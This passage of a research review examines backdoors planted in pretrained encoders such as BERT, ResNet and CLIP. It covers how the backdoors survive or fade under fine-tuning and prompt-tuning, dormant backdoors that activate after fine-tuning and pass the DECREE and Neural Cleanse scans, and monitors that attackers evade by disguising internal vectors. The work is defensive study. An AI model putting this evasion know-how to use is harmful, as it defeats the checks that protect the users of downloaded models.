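*Patronus* reports attack success rates for a BERT fine-tuned on nine tasks. The average was 90% and 91% for the two POR layouts, 45% for NeuBA and 11% for a clean BERT. POR's triggered texts must therefore have stayed mostly on one side of the classification heads' decision boundaries. NeuBA's results varied widely by task. Its triggers succeeded 88% of the time on offensive tweets but only 11% on IMDB film reviews, against 9% for the clean model. A scan would rightly flag the NeuBA encoder, even though its backdoor had almost no effect after fine-tuning on IMDB.

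Fine-tuning on more data can remove a backdoor. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned a BERT with nine POR triggers on samples of 1,000 to 512,000 Amazon reviews. For most triggers, the number of copies needed to change the label did not rise until the sample reached 128,000 reviews, where some triggers had largely stopped working. At 512,000 the attack no longer worked. (Wei and colleagues cite this work for a threshold of 32,000, which doesn't match what Shen and colleagues report.) Wei and colleagues saw success fall more gradually on smaller samples, but they inserted each trigger only once, whereas Shen and colleagues kept adding copies until the label changed. Inserting a trigger once would reveal a fading backdoor sooner.

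Longer training on the same data has much less effect. Over 25 passes through the training set, the number of copies needed rose early and then levelled off. Shen and colleagues reason that repeated passes add no new information once the model has converged, while new examples keep changing the weights. Most of the classification datasets they looked at on Hugging Face had fewer than 100,000 examples, so the backdoor is likely to survive fine-tuning by ordinary users.

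Fine-tuning also weakens some triggers more than others. In a sentiment task, it most weakened the triggers that were relevant to the task. After fine-tuning, "great" took 8.4 copies to work and "bad" took 14.8, while the neutral words "can" and "have" took two or three. This suggests that fine-tuning mostly changes the parts of the encoder that the task uses and leaves the rest, including most backdoors, alone.

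### Prompt-tuning preserves the weights, but not always the attack

Freezing the encoder keeps the backdoor's weights intact, but the soft prompt can still change what the encoder outputs. Wei and colleagues tested 72 combinations of attack, encoder and task, and the attack success rate was above 99% in 39 of them. With BERT-large, however, NeuBA reached only 11% on one inference task and POR only 19% on restaurant ratings.

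The backdoors were more reliable under P-tuning, which adds trainable vectors at the input, than under P-tuning v2, which adds them at every layer. Attack success exceeded 99% in 20 of 24 P-tuning runs and 19 of 48 P-tuning v2 runs. The difference may be due to the attacks as much as the tuning method, because every P-tuning run used BToP and every P-tuning v2 run used NeuBA or POR.

The soft prompt can also leave an attack effective while moving the triggered outputs away from the target. Wei and colleagues prompt-tuned backdoored encoders to tag names in the OntoNotes collection and tested their monitor, which compares each output with the recorded target vectors. The trigger lowered BERT-large's F1 score by 86 points without the monitor and by 62 points with it. For BERT-base, the monitor reduced the drop from 84 points to 27. Wei and colleagues suspect that the trigger still changed the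 output but no longer brought it close to the target. On a smaller name-tagging dataset, the monitor reduced the drop to two points or less for all four encoders.

The attack success rate makes the OntoNotes result look better than it is. For BERT-large, the rate fell from 51% to 14% with the monitor on, probably because it also counts the many words that aren't names.

### Scanning a file and monitoring a running system

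Scanning a downloaded encoder for backdoors happens before the user changes any weights, so fine-tuning can't invalidate the result. A monitor checks whether a particular input is setting off a backdoor, and if it does this by comparing outputs with recorded vectors, it has to keep working on the fine-tuned model.

Fine-tuning changes the vector a trigger produces, so a vector recorded beforehand no longer matches it. *Patronus* calls this the parameter-shift problem. A list of trigger words remains useful after fine-tuning. Training the fine-tuned BERT on correctly labelled texts containing the recovered triggers reduced the average success rate of POR's better layout from 91% to 11%, the same as for a clean model.

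The argument applies to monitors that use recorded vectors, but not to scanning the released encoder. A monitor can also get around the problem fairly simply with more computation. Wei and colleagues describe one that first runs each text through the original encoder and compares the output with the recorded vectors. They set it aside for prompt-tuning because it doubles the computation. On a RoBERTa-base, 1,000 texts took 23.4 seconds instead of 12.1. A user who fine-tunes could keep the original encoder for the same purpose. Its weights never change, so a trigger should still send its output to the recorded vector, even when the fine-tuned copy responds quite differently.

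This only works if the scan found the target vectors, and if the backdoor was active in the file to begin with.

### Backdoors that wake up during fine-tuning

In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) showed that the second condition can fail for image encoders. They built encoders whose backdoor is dormant on release and becomes active when the user fine-tunes on clean images. In a ResNet-50 adapted to sort aerial photographs into 45 classes, the trigger made the model predict the attacker's chosen class 0.01% of the time before fine-tuning and 87% of the time afterwards.

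The same experiments included NeuBA for comparison. Its trigger, by contrast, caused errors 98% of the time before fine-tuning but only 7% afterwards.

Two scanners looked at five of the dormant encoders, both before and after fine-tuning:

- Neural Cleanse, which searches for shortcuts to a label, passed all five as released. After fine-tuning it flagged one, but the attacker's class was not among the five it found most suspicious.
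- DECREE, the collapse-based scanner of Feng and colleagues, passed all five both times.

Neither scanner flagged any of ten clean models. CLIP-Inspector, which was made for the CLIP family of image encoders, flagged all five CLIP models that carried the new backdoor. Its repair cut the trigger's success rate to about 2%, with 95% accuracy on clean images. More general repairs tended to fail later. MIMIC, for example, cut the success rate to below 4%, but it rose again after further fine-tuning, to 47% in one setting.

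The released encoders may have collapsed on triggered images even though DECREE missed the backdoor. The trigger is a faint pattern spread over the whole picture, like that of the CTRL attack, which DECREE also missed. Jin and colleagues checked that the trigger didn't change the released model's predictions, but this doesn't guarantee that its output vectors stayed spread out. Measuring the variance of the output vectors for triggered images before and after fine-tuning would show whether the collapse is already present at release or forms only when the user trains the model.

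The attack is also not task-agnostic, because the attacker has to guess the kind of task and the target class, and needs a small set of similar images. It transferred from one collection of aerial photographs to another that also had a "parking lot" class, flipping 87% of eligible images on ResNet-50 and 49% on CLIP. It failed when the data differed more. With an encoder prepared for photographs of house numbers, the flip rate was 45% after fine-tuning on house numbers but 0.04% after fine-tuning on handwritten digits, even though the fine-tuned model classified 99% of those digits correctly.

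So the attackers hid the backdoor by giving up the generality that makes collapse necessary. The argument for collapse still holds when the attacker doesn't know the task. But a company that downloads an encoder for a common purpose can rely on it less, because many attackers could guess that purpose.

#### Could the same happen with text?

Jin and colleagues point to a counterpart for language models, *Finetuning-Activated Backdoors in LLMs* by Gloaguen and colleagues (2025). It concerns models that output words rather than a vector passed to an unknown head. The method's success didn't carry over when Jin and colleagues adapted it to images. Its trigger worked 97% of the time before fine-tuning and 22% afterwards on the aerial photographs, so it was neither hidden nor durable there.

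An attacker who plants a dormant backdoor in an encoder like BERT would most likely target a standard task such as spam or sentiment classification, where they can find public data much like the user's. A dormant backdoor that activates after fine-tuning on any task would be much harder to build, because different tasks change the weights in different ways and the attack would have to rely on what those changes have in common. For each trigger to produce one label on every task, the representations of triggered texts would still have to collapse after fine-tuning, for the same reason as before.

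Prompt-tuning may offer some protection because it leaves the encoder's weights unchanged, but Jin and colleagues did not test it. In a single run with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, the backdoor still reached a 55% success rate although the user had changed only 2.5% of the parameters.

A user who fine-tunes a downloaded encoder can scan it again afterwards for collapse, using generic text as before. The scan would detect a backdoor that had become active and collapsed the encoder's outputs. However, the fine-tuned model's outputs would also form clusters by label, which may cause some of the false positives on fine-tuned models, and an attacker who guessed the task may have aimed the backdoor at one of those clusters.

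### Checking answers at run time

If neither scan finds anything, defenders can still monitor the finished system. Attackers can disguise a model's internal vectors so that a triggered input looks normal to a monitor that reads them, a known weakness that *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) takes as its starting point. The weakness is smaller for a task-agnostic backdoor in a text encoder because the head and the monitor read the same final vector, so an attacker can't make a triggered text's vector identical to its clean one and still change the label. Vectors in the middle layers are easier to disguise.

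Their alternative compares the model's behaviour on a new input with its behaviour on a small set of trusted examples. The defender makes many slightly altered copies of the model's weights and records each copy's loss on all of these inputs. For a normal input, the losses tend to rise and fall with those of the trusted examples. For a triggered input, they follow the trusted examples' losses much less closely, since the answer comes from a mechanism that the trusted examples don't use.

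Keenan and colleagues tested this on image classifiers and large language models. On the language models, the method ranked a triggered input as more suspicious than a clean one at least 98% of the time across the types of backdoor they tried, including models whose makers had disguised the internal vectors.

The method needs a complete model that makes predictions, so it can't examine a bare encoder. It also runs each new input once through every altered copy of the weights, which takes far more compute than comparing signs with a recorded vector. Because it responds only when a triggered input arrives, it can help someone running a spam filter, but a hub operator can't use it to screen the encoder before people download it.
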